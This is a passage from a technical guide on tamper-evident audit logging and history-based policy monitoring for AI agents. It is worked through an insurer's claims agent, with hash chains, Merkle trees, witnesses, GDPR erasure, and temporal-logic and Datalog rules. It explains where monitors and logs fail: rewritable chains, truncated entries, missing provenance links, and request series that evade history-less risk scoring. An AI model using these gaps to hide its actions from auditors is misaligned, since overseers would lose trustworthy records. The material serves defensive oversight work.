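| BEEP | 6 | 23 | Yes |

Using timing to trace the file to its source would also have failed. The browser's last connection before it saved the file was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between its visit to the malicious page and the save.

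Most long-running programs repeat a loop that handles one item per pass, such as an email or a web request. BEEP treats each pass as a separate unit and records where it begins and ends. It also records when one pass uses data that another left in memory. All 94 long-running programs that the team examined had such loops. BEEP increased running time by less than 1.4% and storage by 12.28% on average.

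To find the loops, BEEP needs trial runs of each program, which may not cover everything the program can do. *MPI*, a later system, has developers mark the tasks in the program instead, and in its evaluation, it produced cleaner graphs with lower overhead than BEEP. The same explosion can happen between machines if software links everything on two computers whenever they connect. *HADES* (2024) limits this by dividing activity into logon sessions.

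An AI agent's work divides naturally by claim. The insurer should start a new conversation for each claim and record anything that passes between conversations, such as shared notes. Without those records, dividing the work would remove false links but also lose real ones, just as splitting at every network read lost the harmful email.

### Joining records across organisations and agents

The fraud score in e4 comes from another company's model, so part of its history is in that company's log. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a way to join such records. Under their design, each party records its own behaviour, and shared identifiers connect the entries:

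1. The insurer's system gives the run a trace identifier.
2. When the agent calls the fraud model, it sends the trace identifier, the identifier of the event that led to the call, its own identity and the identity of whoever it is acting for.
3. The supplier stores these details with its own entry for the request.
4. An investigator collects all entries with that trace identifier from both companies and uses the event identifiers to put them together.

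The proposal has four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, responses and approvals. Action records cover calls to tools and services. Delegation records show who gave authority to whom, and with what limits. Authorisation transition records show changes in permission, such as a new approval or an expiry. If the insurer's agent delegated emailing the shop to a second agent, a delegation record could show that the second agent was allowed only to send email and when that permission expired.

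The supplier's entry is especially useful because it describes the request as it arrived rather than as the agent reported it. The architecture does not protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against operators who all collude. It allows each agent to keep its own audit store, but the insurer would then have to place more trust in whoever runs that agent.

Each sample record has only one parent. The payment in e7 can therefore link to the approval but not also to the proposal or the customer record, so the insurer would still need its own provenance links. The proposal also has a gap in how it handles logins. It builds on OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account, and Sweeney (2026) asked on a mailing list for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead.

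Shared identifiers also create a privacy risk, because other companies can use them to follow a customer's activity across services. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that an organisation could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before a request leaves its systems.

All of this is still an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft was published in May 2026 and revised in September, and the revision expires on 11 March 2027. The IETF has not adopted it. Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on forming a working group, under the title *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the request was refused on 6 July 2026. The draft's field names are placeholders, so the insurer would do better to adopt the method than the format. It could start by requiring the fraud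 model's supplier, by contract, to store the insurer's identifiers with every request.

### Testing for gaps

Sequence numbers are the easiest way to check for missing entries. Each recorder numbers its entries, so if the log goes from 4,411 to 4,413, an entry is missing. This check can't identify events that the recorder never detected, or entries missing from the end of the log.

Start and end markers help reveal entries missing from the end of the log. The insurer's system could write one entry when a run begins and another when it finishes, and include the number of events between them in the second. A start without an end points to a crash or lost entries. Single actions can have markers too. For a payment, the system can write one entry before sending it and one after the bank confirms it. Markers don't help if the system never recorded the run.

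To find events that its own recorders missed entirely, the insurer needs a record that someone else keeps. Suppose the bank's statement for a period shows 10,000 payments and the insurer's log shows 9,940. If every log entry matches a payment on the statement, then:

coverage = 9,940 / 10,000 = 99.4%

The insurer has to match the payments one by one, because false entries can offset missing ones in the totals. If 40 of the 9,940 entries describe payments that the bank never made, only 9,900 entries match. Coverage is then 99%, and 100 of the 10,000 payments are missing from the log.

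Logging 99.4% of 10,000 payments is reassuring only if the 60 missing payments are a random sample. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 payments went out without approval. If entries disappear at random, the log will lack 0.3 of those 50 on average, so an auditor will find nearly all of them. But a script that bypasses the gateway would probably skip the approval step too. All 50 unapproved payments could then be among the missing 60, and the log would show 9,940 payments with no violations.

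The missing payments may also be unusually large. If the 9,940 payments in the log average €1,800 and the 60 missing ones average €50,000, the log is missing 0.6% of the payments but about 14% of the money paid.

The insurer should therefore look for what the 60 payments have in common. If they all fall within a ten-minute outage, the cause is probably technical. If they were spread over several months but went to three accounts, the insurer should investigate those accounts first.

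Other events need other outside records. The insurer can check emails against the mail provider's log and the number of fraud scores against the supplier's bill. No outsider has a record of what was on the approver's screen, so the insurer can check this only with test runs.

A coverage figure also depends on who counted the events. Fatmi defines coverage as 1 minus the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation. Some actions therefore ran without a valid permit, even though none of the listed attempts to bypass the permits succeeded. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but these don't fully explain the difference.

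### What log reduction removes

A complete log may not stay complete, because organisations often shrink logs to save space. Operating-system logs are the main problem. Michael and colleagues cite about 1 GB a day for a workstation and 3 to 33 GB a day for a web server. Organisations often delete such logs within days, and when they keep the logs longer, a simple search for the cause of an event can take days.

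Researchers have proposed several ways to remove entries that investigators are unlikely to need:

- Garbage collection removes entries about things that no longer exist and did not affect anything that does, such as a temporary file that only one program used.
- Causality-preserving reduction removes repeated entries that add no new flow of information. If a program writes to a file twice without reading anything in between, the second write can go.
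- Dependence-preserving reduction removes more. It keeps only enough links for a search to reach the same files, programs and connections as before.

Michael and colleagues tested these methods on six attack scenarios. The methods reduced log size by up to 93.7%, but in the worst case only 7.3% of the evidence related to the attacker survived. Causality-preserving reduction kept every entry that showed a flow of information, but it saved less space. Because network connections are short-lived, garbage collection may delete the entries that show data leaving the company.

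The team's own method, LogApprox, learns which file accesses are normal for each program and removes only those. It kept all the entries that identified the attacks and shrank the logs about as much as earlier methods did. The method depends on telling normal activity from an attack in advance, which may be harder for attacks outside the six scenarios.

A reduced log can be good enough for one use and poor for another. *ProvG-Searcher* (2023) points out that methods designed to preserve causal chains are not well suited to searching for patterns, because a pattern may depend on local details they remove. If the agent emails the repair shop five times in a row, one entry may be enough to show that medical details could have reached the shop, but an analyst looking for unusual behaviour would need all five.

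The insurer can avoid most of these losses by reducing only its operating-system logs. At 2 KB per entry, logging the eight events for each of 10,000 claims takes up 160 MB, less than a fifth of what one workstation's operating system may log in a day.

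## Making alteration detectable

Even if the log holds every event, someone may change it later. Suppose the claimant complains that medical details reached the repair shop. An administrator at the insurer could edit e2 to remove those details, making it look as if the agent never read them. Cryptography can let an auditor detect this edit, though it cannot prevent it.

### Hashes and append-only storage

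A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an input from its hash except by guessing. The software has to put each entry in a single exact format before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.

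Storing a hash next to each entry gives little protection, since the administrator can edit e2 and replace its hash too. Append-only storage is better because it accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. Nian and colleagues put it at level 1 of their integrity scale, above no protection (0) and below hash chains (2) and digital signatures (3). Append-only storage works only while nobody can reconfigure or replace it, which the insurer's own administrators can often do.

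Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, note that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each hash covers an entry together with the previous hash:

- h₀ = a fixed starting value
- hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

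Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The last hash, h₈, therefore depends on all eight entries. If the administrator edits e₂, an auditor who kept a copy of h₈ can recompute the chain and get a different result.

Chaining takes almost no time. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system, took 0.73 microseconds per audit record. The same speed helps anyone who wants to rewrite the log. After editing e2, the administrator only has to recompute seven hashes, h₂ to h₈, which would take about 5 microseconds. Even with a million later entries, the job would take less than a second. The rebuilt chain has no internal errors, so an auditor who never saw the old h₈ cannot tell that anything changed.

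Entries are easy to cut from the end of a chained log, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes an architecture for agents that work across organisations, confirmed this in a short test of its signed log. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. It missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be.

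### Keys that change after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey's own design, from the 1990s, deals with an intruder who takes over the machine that keeps the log. That machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry n, with content Dₙ, type Wₙ and current key Aₙ, it does the following:

1. It computes an encryption key, Kₙ = H("Encryption Key", Wₙ, Aₙ), and encrypts Dₙ with it to get Cₙ.
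2. It extends the hash chain: Yₙ = H(Yₙ₋₁, Cₙ, Wₙ).
3. It computes Zₙ = MAC(Aₙ, Yₙ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a code that nobody can compute or check without the key.
4. It computes the next key, Aₙ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aₙ), and permanently deletes Aₙ and Kₙ.

Suppose an intruder takes over just after the machine has finished with e8. They find A₉ but cannot derive A₂ from it, so they can neither read e2 nor produce a valid code for an altered version. They can delete e8, but they would need A₈ to put anything in its place, including the special entry that closes a log. The trusted machine would notice that the closing entry was missing, although a crash could also leave it missing. The design does not protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder controls what the machine writes.

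This protects an honest insurer against an intruder, but it doesn't protect a claimant against the insurer, because anyone with the starting key can compute all the later keys and forge the whole log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter also note that outsiders cannot check logs that rely on shared keys, and that schemes based on public keys require more computing.

Digital signatures let outsiders check the log. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But if the insurer holds the private key, it can edit e2, rebuild the chain and sign everything again.

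Model providers' signatures don't fill this gap yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' output, including Gemini 3's tool calls, so that their own services can check those parts when a customer sends them back. The signatures don't let third parties verify where the output came from, so the insurer could not use them to convince a claimant.

### Merkle trees

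A hash chain is slow to check when the log is large. To show that e₃ is in the log that ends with h₈, the insurer has to supply the links from e₃ onwards. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, while the paper's prototype needed 3 KB.

It used a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. Laurie (2012), in *Certificate Transparency*, used almost the same tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Laurie defines the tree hash M in two steps:

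- For one entry, M(e₁) = H(0x00 ‖ e₁).
- For n entries, M(e₁ … eₙ) = H(0x01 ‖ M(e₁ … eₖ) ‖ M(eₖ₊₁ … eₙ)), where k is the largest power of two smaller than n.

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 keep entries and internal hashes apart, so nobody can present an internal hash as if it were an entry.

M(1–4) is the hash that covers e1 to e4. With eight entries, k is 4, so the root M(1–8) combines M(1–4) and M(5–8). An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is under the root. To prove that e3 is among the eight, the insurer sends e3 and three hashes.

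| Hash the insurer supplies | What the auditor can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | M(3), directly from e3 |
| M(4) | M(3–4) |
| M(1–2) | M(1–4) |
| M(5–8) | M(1–8), the root |

If the result matches the root the auditor already has, e3 is in the log and unchanged. The three hashes take 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so checking an entry in a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

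A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose an auditor has the root from just after the approval, M(1–6), and the final root, M(1–8). The insurer supplies M(1–4), M(5–6) and M(7–8), and the auditor makes two calculations:

- M(1–6) = H(0x01 ‖ M(1–4) ‖ M(5–6))
- M(1–8) = H(0x01 ‖ M(1–4) ‖ H(0x01 ‖ M(5–6) ‖ M(7–8)))

If both results match the roots, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the insurer had edited e2 between the two versions, M(1–4) would be different, and the insurer could not find three hashes that produce both roots.

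### Outside witnesses

An operator who holds the whole log can rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as a hash chain. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions in a Merkle tree on the user's own computer. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

The remedy is to give each new root to someone the operator doesn't control, such as an auditor or a regulator. Once this witness has M(1–6), the insurer can't edit e2 without the consistency proof failing. The witness needs to store only 32 bytes and doesn't have to see the entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead places this evidence on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no single operator.

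The less often the insurer publishes a root, the longer it can alter records undetected. If it publishes one every hour on the hour, it can still edit the records of an 11:05 payment and an 11:06 email until noon. Crosby and Wallach have the log produce a signed root after every event, which closes this gap if someone collects the roots.

The insurer could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the claimant. Each version would pass its own checks, so witnesses have to compare the roots they receive. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) studies how clients can do this by passing roots among themselves, which researchers call gossip. Crosby and Wallach's guarantees require at least one honest auditor, and some auditor has to check every root. If the insurer knows that nobody will check a root, it can tamper with the entries that root covers.

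The people affected by a decision can be witnesses too. In IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to provide one is evidence against the log. The insurer could send the claimant a similar signed receipt when the claim arrives. If the insurer later deleted e1, the claimant could prove that the entry had existed.

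Business partners can also witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each machine record the other's latest hash in its own log. If the insurer and the supplier of its fraud model did this with every score, the insurer would need the supplier's help to rewrite earlier entries unnoticed.

A witness has to be independent of the parties to the particular dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that the integrity checks in Amazon's CloudTrail logging service require trust in Amazon. Those checks may be enough for a dispute between the insurer and a claimant, but not for one with Amazon.

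### What remains unproved

If e6 records that a person approved €1,800 when nobody did, the hashes preserve the false entry just as they would a true one. PunkGo, for example, records whatever an agent reports about a command it ran, and checks only that the report has the right format. Software errors can also create false entries, as in the Post Office Horizon case, where accounting software showed shortfalls that did not exist.

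Using separate sources can make false entries harder to create. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a design in which an agent gets a random identifier for a high-risk action before taking it. Independent services then sign statements containing the identifier, the facts they checked and an expiry time. For the claim, the approval service could sign that a named person had approved this payment of €1,800. The agent could not invent the approval or reuse one from another claim. But Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a valid signature shows only that the service made the statement, not that the statement is true.

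Hashes also cannot show that the log is complete. A tree with seven entries is as valid as one with eight, so the insurer still needs the comparisons with outside records described earlier. Some designs omit events on purpose. PunkGo doesn't log refused actions, so when an agent attempted 20 actions in one test, the five it had no permission to take left no entries. Zhang suggests logging refusals as an option.

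Other systems let an agent continue when recording fails. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that does this by default. It then seals the run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log, but these protect only what the recorder captured.

### What current systems measured

The most relevant figure for the insurer is Aegis's median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. Nian and colleagues present this as the delay from checking calls and keeping tamper-evident records. The steps they list are extracting the call's text, making a round trip to the checking service, classifying the call and applying the rules. They do not list signing and chaining, although Aegis does both as it processes each call, so the figure does not show how much time those two steps take.

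Other measurements suggest that these methods use little time or memory. *MemLineage* (2026), which protects the stored memory of AI agents, took 81 microseconds to check one signature, or about 1% of Aegis's median delay. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) builds Merkle trees for logs from small connected devices and reports high speeds with little memory use.

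| Source | What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Aegis's full delay per tool call | 8.3 ms median |
| Zhang | Validating and recording one action | 0.7 to 1.3 ms median, about 400 actions per second |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All security checks for a request with one tool call | about 0.17 ms on average |
| *MemLineage* | Full verification of one memory entry | 0.08 ms median |
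| *Governed MCP* | Adding one record to a hash chain | 0.0007 ms |
| *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* | Processing 100,000 log entries | over 130,000 entries per second, under 5 MB of memory |

These numbers are not comparable across systems, because each team timed a different task. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* also warns that its figures come from one laptop and that nobody tested heavy loads or thousands of agents. Even so, all of the delays are small compared with a call to a language model.

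Producing proofs may be a bigger problem than adding entries. In PunkGo, a proof for a log of 10,000 entries contained only 14 hashes (448 bytes) but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the program loaded every hash in the tree first. Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries and found it impractical. In *MemLineage*, the time per proof rose from 16.4 microseconds with 16 entries to 298.7 with 256, about 18 times as long, although the number of hashes in a proof only doubled from four to eight. The tree's four extra levels cannot explain this increase, although the paper attributes it to them. An insurer with millions of entries should therefore test how fast a product generates proofs, as well as how small they are.

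There is less evidence for some broader designs. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a tamper-evident record that links a model's training, testing and deployment to the people who approved each stage. They describe their software's overhead as modest. Salfeld-Nebgen presents a proof of concept and thinks collecting several signed statements may be too slow for routine actions.

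Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report on NovaFabric contains no new experiments and refers to an earlier evaluation. Since that evaluation, he has changed the seal to cover file names as well as contents. This shows why it is important to check exactly what a hash covers, since anything else can change undetected.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

The GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. When the right applies, it conflicts with a permanent log. If e2 contains the claimant's medical details, deleting them changes the entry's hash and looks like tampering.

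The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the log:

1. The insurer stores the data in a separate database with a long random number, r.
2. It puts only a commitment in the log: c = H(r ‖ data). Anyone who later receives the data and r can check them against c.
3. To erase the data, the insurer deletes both the data and r, then logs the deletion as a new event. The commitment stays, so the old hashes still match.

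Another option is to encrypt each claimant's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. Destroying the key also makes copies in old backups unreadable. If the log's hashes cover the encrypted data, as in Schneier and Kelsey's design, auditors can still check them afterwards. Their method of generating keys would not work here, though, because the trusted machine can recreate every key from the starting key. The insurer would need an independent random key for each claimant.

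Without the random number, someone could guess a diagnosis from its hash as easily as an account number. Inclusion proofs carry the same risk. The proof for e3 contains the hash of e4, which records the fraud score, so a recipient who knew e4's other fields could try all 101 scores from 0.00 to 1.00. Adding a random value to every entry prevents this.

Destroying a key works only if no copy survives and nobody breaks the encryption later. The insurer cannot recall encrypted data from a public blockchain, so it should publish only roots there. The GDPR does not define erasure, and whether destroying a key is legally enough may depend on the regulator and the circumstances. The remaining entries can still identify someone, since a claim for €1,800 at 09:00 on a particular day may match only one customer.

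Some useful fields are hard to erase for just one person. The codes that replace account numbers, for example, all depend on one secret key. The insurer cannot destroy that key to erase one claimant's codes without losing everyone else's. A separate key for each claimant would solve this, but analysts could no longer see that two claimants had used the same account.

Erasure also removes evidence. After the insurer deletes the email's text and its random number, an auditor can still confirm that e8 has not changed but can no longer check whether the email contained medical details. The insurer could give the claimant a copy of both before deleting them, so that the claimant can later prove what the email said.

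A dishonest insurer might use erasure as an excuse to destroy embarrassing records. Crosby and Wallach offer a partial safeguard by adding attributes to the tree, such as an expiry date. The insurer can then delete expired entries and prove that it deleted no others. This method suits fixed retention periods. For individual erasure requests, the log should also record who requested and who approved each deletion, without repeating the erased data.

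## Writing rules that refer to past behaviour

An ordinary access rule depends only on who is making the request and what they are requesting. A history-based rule also refers to earlier events, and it must be precise enough for a monitor to apply without human interpretation.

### Where history-based rules came from

An early example comes from finance, where an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a rule for computers. It groups all files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". A person may open a file only if they have already opened one from the same dataset, or have opened nothing in the same class.

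Suppose the system holds data on Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. A new analyst may open any of it. After opening a file on Oil Company-A, the analyst can still open Bank-A's files but not Oil Company-B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, Oil Company-A would be off limits instead. To apply the rule, the system keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each file, and marks every file a person has opened.

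Brewer and Nash compared their rule with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military standard in which fixed labels on people and files determine access. Suppose one analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over. The manager can tell from the labels which files the colleague was allowed to open, but not which ones they opened, and so can't tell whether the change would create a conflict of interest.

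Abadi and Fournet applied the same idea to programs in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003). Systems such as Java based a piece of code's permissions on the functions still running. If function A calls B, B finishes, and A then calls C, the check on C doesn't take B into account, even though B may have changed the data that C uses. In one of their examples, a trusted library calls an outside function and then deletes a file. The outside function could have changed which file the library deletes.

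Their solution is to keep a set of current rights and update it whenever a piece of code runs:

new current rights = old current rights ∩ that code's own rights

The symbol ∩ means the rights in both sets. If the outside function has no right to delete files, the deletion fails even after that function has finished. Trusted code can restore its own rights explicitly. The system needs only the current set, not the whole history. But the set can shrink too far, and Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann objected that this approach, although safe, may block code that has proper authorisation.

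Provenance-based access control, which Park, Nguyen and Sandhu proposed in 2012, lets a rule refer to paths through a provenance graph. A rule could follow the links from an essay to the student who submitted it and stop that student from grading it. In *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties* (2013), Nguyen, Park and Sandhu extended the idea to cases where one person may hold two roles but must not perform both on the same item. They noted that earlier work mostly assumed the information needed to check this was available. The insurer could use such a rule to stop whoever last changed a claim's amount from approving the claim.

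### Three rules for the insurance claim

The rest of this section uses three rules:

- **R1, the approval rule:** before a payment above €1,000, a person must have approved that amount within the last 24 hours, and nobody may have changed the amount since.
- **R2, the payment limit:** one account may receive at most three payments in 30 days.
- **R3, the message rule:** no message to an outsider may have both sensitive data and untrusted content in its causal history.

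Temporal logic works well for R1 and R2, which depend on time. R3 depends on provenance links, which are easier to follow in the language Datalog.

### Past-time temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The past-time version refers only to the present and earlier events, so a monitor can reach a verdict immediately. *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), which describes a monitoring tool, defines the main operators. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements about events.

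| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| PREVIOUS φ | φ was true at the event just before this one |
| ONCE φ | φ is true now or was true at some earlier event |
| HISTORICALLY φ | φ is true now and was true at every earlier event |
| φ SINCE ψ | ψ is true now or was true at some earlier event, and φ has been true at every event after that |

An operator can also have a time limit. ONCE[0, 24 hours] φ means that φ was true at some point in the last 24 hours. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, give the exact definition for SINCE. Let τᵢ be the time of event i. Then φ SINCE[a, b] ψ is true at event i if there is an event j, no later than i, that meets three conditions:

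1. The time between them, τᵢ − τⱼ, is at least a and at most b.
2. ψ is true at j.
3. φ is true at every event after j, up to and including i.

The other operators, except PREVIOUS, can be defined using SINCE. ONCE φ is the same as TRUE SINCE φ, and HISTORICALLY φ is the same as NOT ONCE NOT φ.

Past-time logic can also express deadlines. In an example from the same paper, a system that processes someone's data must notify them within 30 days:

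```
NOT ((NOT notify) SINCE(30 days, ∞) process)
```

In words, the system must never have processed data more than 30 days ago without having sent a notification since. The round bracket before "30 days" excludes exactly 30 days.

These formulas cannot yet distinguish one customer from another. For that, the logic needs FORALL ("for every") and EXISTS ("there is some"). Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, use them to require consent before any use of personal data. Their rule has this form:

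```
FORALL customer, company, field, reason.
  use_data(company, customer, field, reason)
    IMPLIES ONCE gave_consent(customer, company, reason)
```

The names `customer`, `company` and `reason` appear on both sides, so all three have to match. Alice's consent to advertising does not permit the company to use Bob's data, or to use hers for research.

A monitor cannot test every possible account number or message, because there could be infinitely many. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) therefore attaches a condition to each quantifier that limits it to a finite set of values a program can find, such as the messages someone actually sent. Ulus's tool instead adds identifiers to its list as they appear in the data.

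### R1: checking the approval

In temporal logic, the approval rule looks like this. Each formula from here on names only the fields it needs.

```
FORALL claim, amount.
  (pay(claim, amount) AND amount > 1000)
    IMPLIES
  ((NOT change(claim)) SINCE[0, 24 hours]
     (EXISTS p. person(p) AND approve(p, claim, amount)))
```

The monitor evaluates it at e7 as follows:

1. The agent is trying to pay €1,800, which is above €1,000, so the part after IMPLIES has to be true.
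2. At e6, a person approved €1,800 for the same claim.
3. The approval came at 10:40 and the payment at 11:05, so 25 minutes have passed, which is within 24 hours.
4. The only event after e6, up to and including the payment, is e7 itself. It does not change the amount.

The monitor allows the payment. No other event in the run is a payment, so at those events the part before IMPLIES is false and the rule holds automatically.

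The formula checks the amount in two ways. If the agent tried to pay €2,800, the monitor would find no approval for that amount. If someone changed the amount to €2,800 after the approval and then back to €1,800, the amounts would match, but the SINCE condition would fail. The second check works only if the system logs every change. If these changes were missing from the log, the monitor would allow the payment.

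### R2: counting payments

The payment limit needs a count over a moving window:

```
FORALL account.
  COUNT(id. ONCE[0, 30 days] pay(id, account)) ≤ 3
```

Here `id` identifies each payment. At e7, the account has payments from 20 days ago, 12 days ago and now. The count is three, so the monitor allows the new payment, but it would block a fourth tomorrow. The insurer could pay the account again in just over 10 days, when the oldest payment leaves the window.

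Basic temporal logic has no COUNT, but it can express R2 by requiring that no four different payments fall within the window. This takes four variables and six comparisons to check that the payments are all different. A limit of 100 payments would take 101 variables and 5,050 comparisons, so some tools add arithmetic over many events. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) reports that one such tool, MonPoly, supports sums and averages. A sum can count payments by adding 1 for each.

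In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) sent 500 requests, each acceptable on its own, to two versions of a system that scores the risk of agents' actions, one with a history of earlier requests and one without. The version without history approved all 500. The version with history approved only two without review and began refusing requests after 11 actions. Fernandez designed both the system and the test, so the result illustrates the need for history but does not show how often real agents send such a series of requests.

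His other tests are more useful for deciding what to count. An early version of the system counted all of an agent's actions together, so many harmless actions in one area could cause refusals in another. A later version counted separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. This removed the false refusals, but it gave each agent acting on the same resource its own allowance of two approved actions.

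R2 could go wrong in both ways. If the insurer counted payments per agent, its claims agent could not pay a fourth customer. If it counted them per agent and account, ten agents could send 30 payments to one account. The insurer has to count payments per account, across all agents.

### R3: following provenance links with Datalog

Datalog is a database language made up of facts and rules. A fact such as `depends_on(e8, e3)` records that the email depended on the invoice. A rule has a conclusion, followed by the symbol `:-` (read as "if") and a list of conditions separated by commas (read as "and"). Capital letters stand for any event.

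Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog for the rules in FORGE, the monitor described earlier, and R3 is adapted from one of their examples:

```
untrusted(E) :- outside_content(E).
untrusted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), untrusted(F).

sensitive(E) :- personal_data(E).
sensitive(E) :- depends_on(E, F), sensitive(F).

deny(E) :- outside_message(E), untrusted(E), sensitive(E).
```

The first line labels an event untrusted if it brought in outside content, and the next line does so if the event depends on an untrusted event. This second line is recursive, meaning it uses "untrusted" in its own definition, so it can follow a chain of any length. The two `sensitive` lines do the same for personal data, and the last line blocks any outside message with both labels.

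Suppose the insurer supplies the links in the provenance graph and three facts about the events: `outside_content(e3)`, `personal_data(e2)` and `outside_message(e8)`. The software applies all the rules repeatedly until it finds no new facts.

| Round | New untrusted events | New sensitive events | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e3 | e2 | |
| 2 | e5, e8 | e4, e5, e7, e8 | |
| 3 | e6, e7 | e6 | e8 |
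| 4 | None | None | |

The monitor blocks the email whether or not its text contains any medical details, because both labels come from the links alone.

The fraud score in e4 has only the sensitive label. To get that score, the agent sent the claimant's details to another company, so the insurer could reasonably count the request as an outside message too. R3 would still allow it, because the agent sent the request before it fetched the invoice. A rule based on the order of the log would flag e4, since e3 comes before it.

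The payment in e7 has both labels. The only reason R3 does not block it is that the insurer does not classify payments as outside messages. If someone added bank instructions to that category, R3 would block this payment and most others that depended on an invoice from a website.

Datalog rules can also use "not". In another example from Palumbo and colleagues, the monitor blocks a protected action if there is no approval:

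```
deny(A) :- protected_call(A), not has_approval(A).
```

The software has to finish working out which actions have approval before it applies this rule. *Stratified negation* guarantees that this is possible by banning circular definitions, such as "p if not q" together with "q if not p".

Datalog treats anything it cannot derive from the facts as false. If an approval is missing from the log, the rule above blocks the action, which is inconvenient but safe. But if a provenance link is missing, R3 may let a leak through.

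### Which notation to use, and what it costs

| | R1: approval | R2: payment limit | R3: outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs counting? | No | Yes | No |
| Needs clock time? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs causal links? | No | No | Yes |
| More convenient notation | Temporal logic | Temporal logic with counting | Datalog |
| What the monitor must keep | Time of the latest valid approval for each claim and amount | Times of the last three payments to each account | Two labels for each event |

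The insurer could write all three rules in Datalog if its software adds arithmetic and counting, which basic Datalog lacks. R1 would be longer because it would need an explicit condition that no change came between the approval and the payment. Ordinary temporal logic cannot follow provenance links through an unknown number of steps. *Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (2022) uses a variant whose operators follow the paths of messages between devices, so it can express causal order. It would be simpler for the recording software to work out the two labels as it logs each event. R3 then needs only the labels on e8.

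The amount of memory a rule needs depends mostly on its time limits. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that operators without a time limit need a fixed amount of storage, while those with one may require storing a varying set of time intervals. But R1 and R2 need very little. For R1, a newer approval always expires later than an older one for the same amount, so the monitor can discard the older one. For R2, the monitor only has to store the dates of each account's last three payments, and it can refuse a new payment if all three fall within the past 30 days.

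The running time of Datalog rules like these grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of facts, such as its square. R3 takes less time than that limit allows, since the software needs to examine each link only once per label. Starting a new conversation for each claim keeps the number of links small, which makes the rule faster as well as more accurate.

The insurer also has to check how its software measures time. Reelay, for example, has a mode that measures time limits in steps instead of hours. In that mode, "24" in R1 would mean the last 24 messages.

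A monitor that stores so little may not be able to adopt a new rule. The stored approval times are enough if the insurer shortens the limit in R1 to 12 hours, but if it extends the limit to 48 hours, the monitor may already have deleted approvals that would now count. It then has to reread the log, which must still cover that period. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider proved that a program can decide in advance whether a monitor's stored information will always be enough for a given change, but in the worst case the calculation is far too slow to be practical for rules with exact clock times.

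### Ambiguous source text

Many rules start as ambiguous prose. Garg and colleagues discuss a requirement to answer a customer's request "at the earliest feasible time" and within 30 days. A program can check the 30-day limit but can't judge what was feasible, so their logic marks such conditions as subjective and leaves them to a human reviewer.

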